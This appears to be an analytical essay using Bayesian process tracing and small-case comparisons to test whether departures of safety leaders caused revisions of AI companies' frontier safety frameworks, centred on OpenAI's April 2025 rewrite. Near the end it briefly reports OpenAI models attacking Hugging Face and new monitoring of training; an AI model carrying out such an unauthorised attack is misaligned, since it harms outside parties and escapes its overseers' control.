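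## Weighing the evidence with numbers: OpenAI in spring 2025

Outsiders studying the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 have two versions of the document, a short post by the head of Preparedness who left, and a few remarks by a spokesperson. They lack a message in which an executive explained what the company would do without that leader, which would be excellent evidence. Bayesian analysis is a way to combine the weak evidence they do have. The investigator estimates how probable each item would be under each explanation, then calculates how much the items together should shift belief.

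### What happened in March and April

On 14 April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he was "back to building", 11 years after he last contributed code. Three weeks earlier, he had left the Preparedness post and become an intern on an OpenAI team that applies AI to healthcare. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework around noon on 15 April, shortly after Obsolete asked the company for comment.

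A spokesperson said Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version. OpenAI had also recently restructured its safety organization and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", a staff committee. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months. If the two-month figure is right, she took charge in mid-February, about five weeks before Candela left his post.

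Obsolete describes the Safety Advisory Group as new in version 2, but AGORA's copy of version 1 shows that OpenAI created the group in December 2023. Version 1 made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework, while version 2 gives the group oversight of it and assigns the team no duties. The two documents therefore confirm that governance of the framework moved from the team to the group, but the spokesperson is the only source for when this happened.

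Obsolete's question almost certainly did not affect the wording, because a 21-page policy takes more than a few hours to write, but it might have affected the hour of publication. Agarwal gave Axios an interview about the changes, which suggests that OpenAI had planned the launch, although it could have arranged the interview that day.

Candela never had a formal veto, so if he resisted the revision, he had to do it by persuasion. Under version 1, any team could propose a change, the Safety Advisory Group assessed it, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The leadership could also decide without the group, which could not "filibuster".

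### What changed in the text

| Subject | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked categories of catastrophic risk | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, together with chemical and biological weapons | A topic for research, without thresholds |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical; OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept the risk at medium or below | High and critical; OpenAI can release a high-capability model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
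| Rivals' releases | No clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the evaluations | Third parties test models when OpenAI thinks it warranted |
| Models that act against their developers' intentions | One sentence | A list of possible safeguards, some of them for use inside the company |

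OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the removal of persuasion to a new definition that limits the framework to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit, and said it would handle the risk through its rules for political uses of its products and its investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, which makes the timing look convenient. If they had reached the next level, version 1 would have barred their release until safeguards brought the risk back down.

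OpenAI wrote that it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. This explanation is hard to reconcile with version 1, which set "medium" as the limit for release, but it may still describe what staff did in practice.

The clause on rivals lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements only after it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

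### Why reviewers disagreed

Reviewers disagreed partly because they compared the new text with different things. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compared it with version 1, which had promised tests on models that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to be as dangerous as possible in a given field. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping that promise, though he was happy overall to see an update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a clause-by-clause review, compared the new text with the company's conduct. It calls the new wording on outside checks "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had ignored the old promise of audits. Both assessments could be right, since a company can weaken a promise without changing what it does.

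They also disagreed about whether OpenAI had stopped addressing the risk of persuasion or only moved it to its terms of service. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights manipulated media and thought the downgrade was a mistake. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with the risk, because tests before release measure persuasion badly.

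The clause on rivals divided people most. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took it as a sign that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. In the clause-by-clause review, the reviewer approves of it because promising to announce any reduction in safeguards is better than reducing them silently, but doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. Press summaries made the clause sound looser than it is. Goldman and Kahn left out the conditions when they wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

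According to the same article, OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk. That is accurate only for the risk remaining after safeguards. Under version 1, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. Version 2 replaces that score with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could mean almost anything, according to the clause-by-clause review.

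People disagree widely about whether the framework became weaker overall, so an investigator does better to explain particular changes. The clause on rivals is a good choice because even its defenders agree that it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in some circumstances.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule follows from a basic fact about probability that Bennett and colleagues use to derive it. The probability that an explanation *H* is true and that evidence *E* exists can be written in two ways:

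P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*)

If we write this equation for two explanations and divide one by the other, P(*E*) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator considers two explanations equally probable, so the odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is 80% likely under the first and 40% likely under the second has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 2 to 1, which gives the first explanation a probability of 67%. With several pieces of evidence, the investigator multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

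Fairfield and Charman divide the work into three steps. First, the investigator lists mutually exclusive explanations and gives each a prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence. Equal priors are reasonable for an investigator who doesn't want to favor any explanation. Second, the investigator divides the evidence into manageable items. Third, for each explanation, the investigator imagines a world in which it is true and asks how surprising each item of evidence would be there.

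They recommend expressing likelihood ratios in decibels, as engineers do for sound. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, 10 is 10 decibels and 1,000 is 30 decibels. This lets analysts add weights instead of multiplying ratios, and people are used to judging loudness on such a scale. The statistician I. J. Good thought that one decibel, roughly the change from even odds to odds of 5 to 4, was about the smallest change in belief that people could reliably quantify.

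Fairfield and Charman's worked example concerns a tax break for Chilean shareholders, most of them very rich. Center-left governments had repeatedly failed to abolish it because the right opposed them. During the 2005 presidential campaign, the right's candidate blamed the government for inequality. President Ricardo Lagos challenged him to help abolish the tax break within 24 hours, and the right gave in. Fairfield and Charman compared four explanations: the president's challenge, Chile's tradition of consensus, ordinary competition for the typical voter, and a decline in the tax break's value to the right's supporters.

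They used six pieces of evidence, including a right-wing legislator's admission that his side had accepted the reform to protect its candidate. They judged most of these items to be about 1,000 times as likely if the challenge had worked as they would be under at least one rival explanation. They also imagined a very skeptical reader who initially put the probability that the challenge had worked at 0.0003%. That reader would reach 97% after four items and near certainty after six.

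Evidence about AI companies is seldom that strong. In the OpenAI case, the largest likelihood ratio below is 2.7.

### Three explanations and three pieces of evidence

The explanations need wording that makes them exclusive:

- **A: The exit removed resistance.** Candela had been holding back changes such as the clause on rivals, and they went through because he left.
- **B: One reorganization produced both.** OpenAI moved control of the framework to a different group. That led to Candela's exit and to the new text, and his exit by itself changed nothing in it.
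- **C: Competition drove the revision.** OpenAI changed the framework in response to its rivals, and would have done so without either the exit or the reorganization.

Each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third. The evidence excludes the closeness of the two dates because all three predict it about equally well. The likelihoods are illustrative, and the reasons for them matter more than the numbers.

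The first item is the spokesperson's statement that Candela was closely involved in preparing version 2. Under B, this is plausible because he ran the team that maintained the framework until the reorganization took effect, so it gets 0.8. Under C, executives worried about competitors might have relied on him or bypassed him, so it gets 0.6. Under A, the company would be describing an opponent of the changes as one of the people who prepared them. It might do that to hide a quarrel, but it could also have said nothing about his role, so the item gets 0.3.

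The second item is the statement that governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group, with Agarwal in charge for two months. B requires a reorganization before the exit, so the likelihood of this item under B is 0.8. A and C don't require one, but companies reorganize often, so the likelihood is 0.3 under A and 0.4 under C.

The third item is the clause on rivals. A company that revised its framework because of competition would very probably mention competitors, so the likelihood of the clause is 0.9 under C, compared with 0.4 under A and B.

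| Evidence | A: exit removed resistance | B: one reorganization | C: competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candela was closely involved (spokesperson) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Governance had already moved (spokesperson) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Clause on rivals (published text) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All three multiplied | 0.036 | 0.256 | 0.216 |
| **Probability** | **7%** | **50%** | **43%** |

The priors are equal and cancel, so each explanation's probability is its product divided by 0.508, the sum of the products. For B, that is 0.256 ÷ 0.508, or about 50%.

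B ranks first, but only slightly ahead of C, with odds of 0.256 to 0.216, or about 1.2 to 1. That is 0.7 decibels, less than the smallest difference Good thought people could reliably judge. B leads A by about 8.5 decibels, which is noticeable but far short of the 30 that Fairfield and Charman would call decisive.

### Two statements from one spokesperson

The calculation treats the two statements as independent evidence, but the same spokesperson made both to the same reporter. If the spokesperson wanted to present the exit as orderly, both statements would have served that purpose. The first statement should therefore make the second less surprising, whichever explanation is true.

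To allow for this, the second likelihood should be the probability of the second statement given both the explanation and the first statement. Suppose the spokesperson had only repeated that Candela was closely involved. Given the first statement, the repetition would be nearly certain under every explanation, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1 and it would change almost nothing. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* (Fairfield and Charman 2018) makes the same point about a fact that enters an analysis twice by accident. A correct calculation counts the fact once, because "*X* and *X*" is logically the same as "*X*".

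In the Chilean study, Fairfield and Charman merged statements by President Lagos and a finance official into one item because the two men had probably discussed the reform and reached a shared view. Fairfield and Charman also thought that further interviews with government staff who told the same story added little.

Leaving out the second statement shows how much the result depends on it. The products become 0.12, 0.32 and 0.54, and the probabilities become 12%, 33% and 55%. B and C change places in the ranking, and A stays last.

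Leaving the statement out is probably too harsh, because the two statements concern different facts and the published text supports the second by giving the Safety Advisory Group a larger role. A middle course is to keep it but raise its likelihood under A and C, the explanations that don't need it. Raising both likelihoods to 0.6 gives 11% for A, 39% for B and 50% for C. C overtakes B once its likelihood for this statement passes 0.47, which nobody can distinguish from the original 0.4 by introspection.

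### Which conclusions survive

We can test the result by changing the numbers in ways that a critic might reasonably propose.

| Change to the calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 50% | 43% |
| Leave out the governance statement | 12% | 33% | 55% |
| Ignore both of the spokesperson's statements | 24% | 24% | 53% |
| Raise the clause on rivals to 0.6 under A and B | 8% | 59% | 33% |
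| Add Candela's post (0.8 under A, 0.6 under B, 0.8 under C) | 8% | 43% | 49% |
| Start with A at 50% and the others at 25% | 13% | 47% | 40% |
| Move every likelihood by 0.1 in A's favor | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| Move every likelihood by 0.15 in A's favor | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Some of these changes have good reasons behind them. OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and Anthropic's policy already had an exception for competitors' behavior. OpenAI's drafters could have taken the idea for their clause from that policy without any new pressure from rivals, which would make the clause more likely under A and B. Candela's post counts slightly against B because he presented the move as his own choice, though people often describe a reassignment that way.

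The order of B and C depends on the exact numbers used. Three of the seven changes in the table put C ahead, and more evidence of the same quality could do so too. For example, a week before the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. If that report is slightly more likely under C than under B, say 0.7 against 0.5, C moves ahead. These numbers therefore don't justify claiming that a reorganization probably explained the revision, since that result depends on how the estimates were rounded.

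The low probability of A, that the exit removed resistance, is more robust. To end at 50%, a reader would have to start out 87% sure of A, or 78% sure if the governance statement is left out. A also still ranks last if every likelihood is corrected by 0.1 in its favor. But if the corrections reach 0.15, A ranks first, and errors of that size are quite possible in guesses like these.

A's last place also depends on treating the spokesperson's words as informative. A skeptic could argue that a company would say a departing leader was closely involved whether or not it was true, and would have the most reason to say so if he had been fighting the changes. Ignoring both statements leaves A and B tied at 24%, with C ahead by a ratio of 2.25 that comes from a single clause.

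No explanation reaches 60% in any row. The safest conclusion is that the public evidence gives little support to the claim that Candela's exit removed resistance, and doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

Better evidence could still overturn this conclusion. For example, a lawsuit might produce an email showing that Candela's objection had kept the clause on rivals out of the draft until March. If that email were 20 times as likely under A as under B or C, it would raise the probability of A from 7% to 60%.

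The percentages also assume that one of the three explanations is true. OpenAI gave other reasons for the revision, including that its models would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm and that it had learned from more than a year of using the old framework. Adding these reasons as a fourth explanation, with likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and an equal prior, gives 5% for A, 36% for B, 31% for C and 28% for the fourth. A, B and C all lose probability even though there is no new evidence against them.

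### The case against the numbers

Zaks argued in 2020 that Bayesian process tracing, as scholars then practiced it, introduced more bias than it removed. One of her objections is that researchers have to invent the probabilities. Nobody can calculate how often a spokesperson would describe a former head of Preparedness as closely involved, the way physicists can calculate how often an instrument will give a certain reading. An invented 0.3 looks like a measurement once it is in a table, and the final 7% looks even more precise.

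Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They write that numbers may "disguise that ambiguity with false precision", and that giving a range instead of a single figure only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. In their experience, a day or two of intensive training is not enough to learn to use the method well, and people's reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their appendix analyzing the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

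Fairfield and Charman also had trouble with a check that Zaks regards as important. In theory, the order in which an investigator considers the evidence can't affect the result. When they went through their six items in a different order, some of their likelihoods for the whole body of evidence differed by several orders of magnitude. They then revised both sets of numbers until they matched. Defenders can say the check worked because it exposed inconsistent judgments, but critics can reply that adjusting the numbers until they match doesn't show that either set was right.

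Fairfield and Charman warn that when evidence points in different directions, small changes in the probabilities may shift the result from one explanation to another. That describes B and C. Fairfield and Charman see more value in using the numbers to locate a disagreement. Two people who differ about OpenAI might find that they agree on the clause and the reorganization, and disagree only about whether a company would describe an opponent of a policy as one of its authors. They could then look at how OpenAI had described other people who left after a dispute.

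Zaks's other main objection concerns rival explanations that can both be true, and B and C illustrate it. Competition may have led OpenAI to reorganize its safety work, and the reorganization may then have produced both the exit and the new text. As originally worded, neither B nor C covers this possibility, because under C competition would have had its effect even without the reorganization.

Bennett and colleagues would add this combined account as a separate explanation, which changes the result considerably. It predicts the spokesperson's statements as well as B does and the clause as well as C does, so its likelihoods are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. With four equal priors, its probability is 53%, compared with 24% for B, 20% for C and 3% for A. But a combined account can nearly always match the highest likelihood among its parts, so a good fit is less impressive than it looks. It also requires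 more things to be true, so it may deserve a lower prior. If its prior is 10% and the others have 30% each, its probability is 27%, below both B and C.

This remedy answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. The ranking may depend on how much researchers penalize complexity, and they can't determine the right penalty from the evidence, though A ranks last in both versions.

### A p-value for a single case

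Matias López and Jake Bowers propose an alternative that requires neither priors nor likelihoods. They adapt the p-value, which here is the probability of finding evidence at least as favorable to one's own explanation if a rival explanation were true. A small p-value means that such evidence would be unlikely under the rival explanation.

A p-value requires a random process, and a single historical case doesn't have an obvious one. López and Bowers supply one by treating the evidence as balls that the investigator draws from an urn without looking. Suppose seven of an investigator's ten clues favor the working explanation. The investigator gives the rival explanation the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the urn holds seven balls that favor the working explanation and eight that favor the rival. The chance that ten draws include all seven balls favoring the working explanation is 56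 in 3,003, or 1.9%. Most researchers would count that as strong evidence against the rival, because it is below the usual 5% threshold.

The same calculation for OpenAI uses very little evidence. In the comparison of B with A, the two statements favor B and the clause favors neither. The p-value is the chance of drawing both of B's balls in two draws from an urn with two balls for B and three for A, which is 10%. If the two statements amount to one clue, the urn has one ball for B and two for A, and the chance of drawing B's ball in one draw is about 33%. In the comparison of B with C, two clues favor B and one favors C, which gives a p-value of 30%. All three values are well above 5%.

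The method can also allow for biased evidence. A company chooses what its spokesperson says, so an outsider may find clues for B more easily than clues for A. If each ball for B is twice as likely to be drawn as each ball for A, the p-value for the two statements rises from 10% to 23%. An investigator can increase the assumed bias further to find how much would change the conclusion.

This simple version avoids invented probabilities, but it counts clues without weighing them. The email about Candela's objection and a vague remark to a reporter would each count as one ball. The investigator must still decide which explanation each clue favors and how many clues a set of related statements contains. A p-value of 10% means that such evidence would turn up 10% of the time if A were true, not that A has a 10% chance of being true. It therefore can't be used to rank three explanations or to take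 account of what an investigator already knew.

With three clues, neither method can do much more than show how little evidence there is. The urn method is more useful when an investigator has a dozen or more clues of similar strength from separate sources, such as interviews with people who worked on different drafts. Bayesian analysis is better suited to a few clues of very unequal strength, which a lawsuit or leak is likely to produce.

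## Comparing a handful of companies

When evidence from inside one company runs out, an investigator can look at others. One company may have lost a safety leader and left its framework unchanged, while another rewrote its framework although its safety leaders stayed. A dozen companies are too few to estimate the average effect of a departure, but they can refute some general claims, and a good comparison can suggest what to look for inside a single case.

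### Mill's two methods

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement compares cases with the same outcome to find the one other circumstance they share. His method of difference compares a case that has the outcome with a case that lacks it, where the two are otherwise alike in every respect but one. That difference is the cause, or an indispensable part of it.

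The method of agreement can't isolate the cause of the major policy revisions that Anthropic published in February 2026 and OpenAI in April 2025, because the companies had several circumstances in common. Both had lost a safety leader within the previous month. Both also faced strong competitors, expected their models to reach dangerous thresholds before long, and rewrote what they would do if a competitor was less careful.

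We can apply Mill's method of difference by comparing OpenAI with itself at two times. A new framework came out within a month of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela leaving the Preparedness post in March 2025, but none came out for almost six months after Miles Brundage left in October 2024. A safety leader left in both cases, so the departure can't explain the difference, and the method rules it out as a cause.

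That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the outcome has the same single cause in every case. If a departure weakens some frameworks and competition weakens others, the cases won't share a cause for the method of agreement to find. The second is that chance plays no part, so a cause that is present always produces its effect. The third is that the investigator has listed every relevant factor. If a new head of research made a decision that nobody outside the company heard about, the investigator will leave it out of the comparison and attribute its effect to a listed factor.

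Mill didn't think politics met these conditions, because no two countries differ in only one respect and most social events have several causes at once. AI companies don't meet them either, for the same reasons.

### Lieberson's objection

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson's *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) uses road accidents to show how badly the methods can go wrong. Two drunk drivers each run a red light. One hits a car coming from the right, and the other gets through because no car is coming. By the method of difference, the car from the right caused the accident, and the drinking and the red light did not, because both drivers had those in common. Comparing Candela with Brundage rules out the departure as a cause in the same way.

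Chance makes this worse. Suppose a departure raises the probability of a revision in the next three months from 10% to 40%, a large effect (the figures are invented). An investigator compares one company that lost a leader with one that didn't. In 36% of such comparisons (40% × 90%), only the company that lost its leader revises its framework. In 58%, both companies revise or neither does, and the method wrongly rules out the departure as a cause. In the other 6%, only the company that kept its leader revises, so the departure seems to prevent revisions.

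Defenders of small comparisons, including George and Bennett in their book on case studies, accept most of this. They usually reply that nobody should rely on the comparison alone. The comparison narrows the list of explanations, and within-case evidence then shows whether a remaining explanation operated and whether the comparison eliminated one too soon. In the road example, the second driver's blood alcohol and footage of the junction would show how close that driver came to a crash.

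This reply relies mostly on the within-case evidence and uses the comparison mainly to help an investigator choose where to look. OpenAI probably had a rewrite well under way when Candela left. If no rewrite was under way when Brundage left, a departure may matter only when there is a draft for the leader to oppose. An investigator would then start by asking for the date of the first draft.

### What the two companies' records show

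Anthropic has revised its framework often and lost few safety leaders. In December 2026 it still listed version 3.4 as the latest. The only clear departure of a safety leader was Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026.

OpenAI's record is almost the reverse. It has published one full rewrite and has lost leaders again and again. To the six events between the two versions of its framework we can add three later ones:

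- Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo.
- OpenAI broke up the Mission Alignment team in February 2026.
- The reorganization of summer 2026, which removed Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Dylan Scandinaro from their posts, counts as one event. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had run the Safety Advisory Group when version 2 came out, left in July as well.

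OpenAI may soon complete a second rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. It told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". News coverage up to early December mentions no published successor.

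| Company | Framework versions | Departures of safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nine, from 1.0 (September 2023) to 3.4 (July 2026) | One |
| OpenAI | Two (December 2023 and April 2025), with a rewrite announced | Nine |
| Google DeepMind | At least four, from 1.0 (May 2024) to 3.1 (April 2026) | Not counted; a large risk team was due to move in September 2026 |
| Meta | A published framework, the Frontier AI Framework | Not counted |
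| xAI | A published framework, the Risk Management Framework | Not counted |

METR's December 2025 list gave no version number for Meta or xAI, and we can't include either company in the comparison without dated lists of its policy versions and departures. For Anthropic and OpenAI, we can count how many departures were followed by a revision within three months, and how many revisions came within three months after a departure.

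| | With the other event | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten departures: did a revision follow? | 2 (Sharma, Candela) | 8 (all at OpenAI) |
| Nine revisions: did a departure come first? | 4 (Anthropic's 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2; OpenAI's version 2) | 5 (Anthropic's 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4) |

The five revisions in the last cell show that a safety leader's recent departure isn't necessary for a company to revise its framework, and the eight departures above them show that a departure isn't sufficient for a prompt revision.

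These conclusions don't depend much on the three-month window. With a six-month window, Brundage's and Lilian Weng's exits also count as followed by a revision, and all five of Anthropic's 2026 revisions fall within the window after Sharma's exit. But Anthropic's three revisions of 2024 and 2025 still have no known departure in the window before them, and five of OpenAI's departures still have no revision in the window after them. The six months after the summer 2026 exits aren't over yet.

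One counterexample can refute a claim that departures are necessary or sufficient for revisions, but not a claim that they make revisions more likely. The table provides only modest evidence on that second claim. If each of OpenAI's nine departures had a 40% chance of being followed by a revision within three months, we would see one or none only 7% of the time. If the chance were 10%, close to the rate for any three months at OpenAI, we would see one or none 77% of the time. But some of the three-month windows overlap because leaders left within weeks of each other. Merging those departures leaves seven events and changes the figures to 16% and 85%. A count this low is therefore about five times as likely if departures have a small effect on timing as it is if they have a large one.

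A particular departure may still have mattered. The philosopher J. L. Mackie pointed out that a short circuit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a house fire, since fires have other causes and most short circuits burn nothing. But a short circuit can cause a particular fire if something flammable is nearby and there is no sprinkler. Similarly, Candela's exit could have affected a draft that was ready in March 2025, even if there was no draft to affect when Jan Leike left 11 months before the revision.

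Comparing totals would be even more misleading, because Anthropic and OpenAI count versions differently. Anthropic had one departure and eight revisions, while OpenAI had nine departures and one revision. Losing safety leaders could plausibly stop a company from revising its framework, since the people who leave are often the ones who maintain it, but the difference in counting is a simpler explanation for these totals.

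### Version numbers and what they miss

Anthropic gives its policy a new version number even for small changes. Version 2.2 amended a footnote, and Anthropic wrote that neither of the main updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance. OpenAI has used a new version number only for a complete rewrite. In May 2026 it put new material in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone who counts that document as a revision would have to pair it with the breakup of the Mission Alignment team three to four months earlier.

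Counting only major revisions makes the companies more comparable but leaves just three revisions: Anthropic's 2.0 and 3.0 and OpenAI's version 2. Two of these came just after a departure, so only Anthropic's 2.0 is evidence that a major revision doesn't require one. Even that evidence is disputable, because Anthropic's announcement of version 2.0 also named Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer, replacing Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who had held the post for a year. If a change of officer counts as a departure, all three major revisions came with one. The two-by-two table omits this handover because it became public at the same time as the revision, so outsiders can't tell which the company decided first.

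A minor version update can also contain a real change. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some details, but fewer employees will be able to check the full report.

Dating the versions is harder at Google. Google DeepMind's list of versions ends with version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which strengthened the framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the changes included tracking some risks before they reach a critical level and raising security against misuse to a standard called Level 2+. The company announced them by adding a passage to its September 2025 post about version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A researcher who used the date at the top of that post would date version 3.1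 seven months too early.

An error in the other direction could make a departure seem to have had an effect when it had none. On 23 September 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) covered new tracked levels and the Level 2+ standard, which sounds very much like version 3.1. A few weeks earlier, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reported that Google would move about 90 risk assessors out of DeepMind that September and into the unit that handles public policy and government relations. If Google published a new version in September, it strengthened its framework within weeks of moving the team. If the September article was late coverage of version 3.1, the revision came more than four months before the move, so the move can't have caused it.

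The text of a policy is also only part of what a company does, and practice can depart from the text before the text changes. When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its compliance with the old policy. It found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed testing.

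OpenAI changed its practice in the opposite direction in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. The company said it would update its framework later. It was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. A researcher who read only the framework would have missed these changes.

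The eight OpenAI departures that weren't promptly followed by a policy revision may still have affected safety. A company could lose its head of testing, halve the testing time and leave every clause of its policy unchanged, and the table would show a departure with no effect. To catch such changes, an investigator needs measures of practice from before and after the departure, such as how many days testers had with each model, how many people worked on the tests and whether the company published the results on time.

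OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules and has named two reasons for changing its approach: its own models' attack on Hugging Face and Astra's abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) lists the same two. The company gave these reasons soon after several safety leaders had left, so somebody will probably link the new rules to those departures. Before OpenAI publishes the rules, investigators can write down which clauses they would expect to change under each explanation.

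### Exits unrelated to policy

Better comparisons would need departures unrelated to the framework. A fatal accident, for example, rules out both a common cause and anticipation. If frameworks change more after such deaths than they otherwise would, the loss of the leader is the likely reason. A single death would prove little, because a revision can follow it by coincidence. Several could help separate a leader's effect from the conditions that make leaders leave.

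The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this idea to study national leaders in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). Comparing economic growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is misleading, since a bad economy can force a leader out. They therefore looked at 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, leaving out assassinations because political or economic trouble may provoke them. They compared each country's growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after.

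A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, so the gains and losses could cancel out. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than it normally does, in either direction, and found that it did. The effect was strongest in autocracies, particularly where leaders faced few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies.

The same test would suit safety frameworks, because a departure may either weaken or strengthen a framework. The result for democracies is also relevant, because someone in Sharma's position has to persuade a chief executive and a board. Losing that person may therefore matter less than losing someone who can decide alone.

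Illness can serve the same purpose. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executives were hospitalized, but found no similar effect for other senior executives. Safety leaders are nearly always in that second group. But profit is a poor measure of influence over a policy clause, because a safety leader could have a large effect on the framework and almost none on earnings.

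### Directors who leave before bad news

Deaths can also help show whether people leave because they see trouble coming. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examines independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for its management. After one of them left unexpectedly, the company's shares and profits tended to do worse, and it was more likely to have to correct its accounts or be sued by shareholders.

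Losing a good director might have weakened the company's oversight and led to these problems, or the director might have seen the problems coming and left to avoid them. To find out which, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz studied directors who had died, since a death removes a director without revealing anything about the company's future. They concluded that directors anticipating problems explained the pattern better than the loss of the directors did.

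Suppose, using invented figures, that a weaker framework follows within a year of 30% of resignations, 12% of deaths and 10% of ordinary dates. Losing the leader then accounts for about two of the 20 percentage points between resignations and ordinary dates. The other 18 reflect why people resign, including what they know about the company's plans. This assumes that leaders who resign had as much influence as leaders who die. If those who resign were fighting hardest for the framework, losing them may matter more, and the two-point estimate would be too low.

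Like these directors, safety leaders know about plans that outsiders don't and have reputations to protect. But safety leaders have more reason to stay and argue, because leaving means giving up a full-time job and perhaps unvested shares, while a director usually gives up a part-time post. The study therefore can't show that Sharma or Candela anticipated a revision. It does show that anticipation is common enough elsewhere for an investigator to take it seriously from the start, even when a farewell letter doesn't mention it.

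### Whether any AI company exit comes close

None of the ten departures in the table is known to have resulted from death or illness. The closest case is that of Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. According to TNW, Simo stepped down in July 2026 after a diagnosis of chronic illness and became a part-time adviser. But Simo wasn't a safety leader, and kept some influence at OpenAI as an adviser. Several safety leaders left that same summer, so if the framework had changed soon afterwards, nobody could have separated the effect of Simo's exit from theirs.

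Candela's move back to technical work is the closest case by role, but it happened at about the same time as the reorganization of the framework's governance. Sharma's letter mentioned both poetry and pressure at work. Scandinaro left Anthropic for a job at OpenAI. A job offer comes from outside, but people who are unhappy with their employer's plans are more likely to accept one.

Temporary absences, such as a hospital stay, parental leave or a visa problem abroad, may be more useful than permanent exits. If drafters removed a clause while a safety leader was away and restored it when the leader came back, that would be strong evidence that the leader had been protecting it. An investigator with access to the draft history should also ask for the leader's calendar. If the leave was planned, the drafters could have scheduled the change for it. That would make the leave a poor natural experiment,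 but a message showing that they did so would be better evidence of the leader's influence than the comparison itself.
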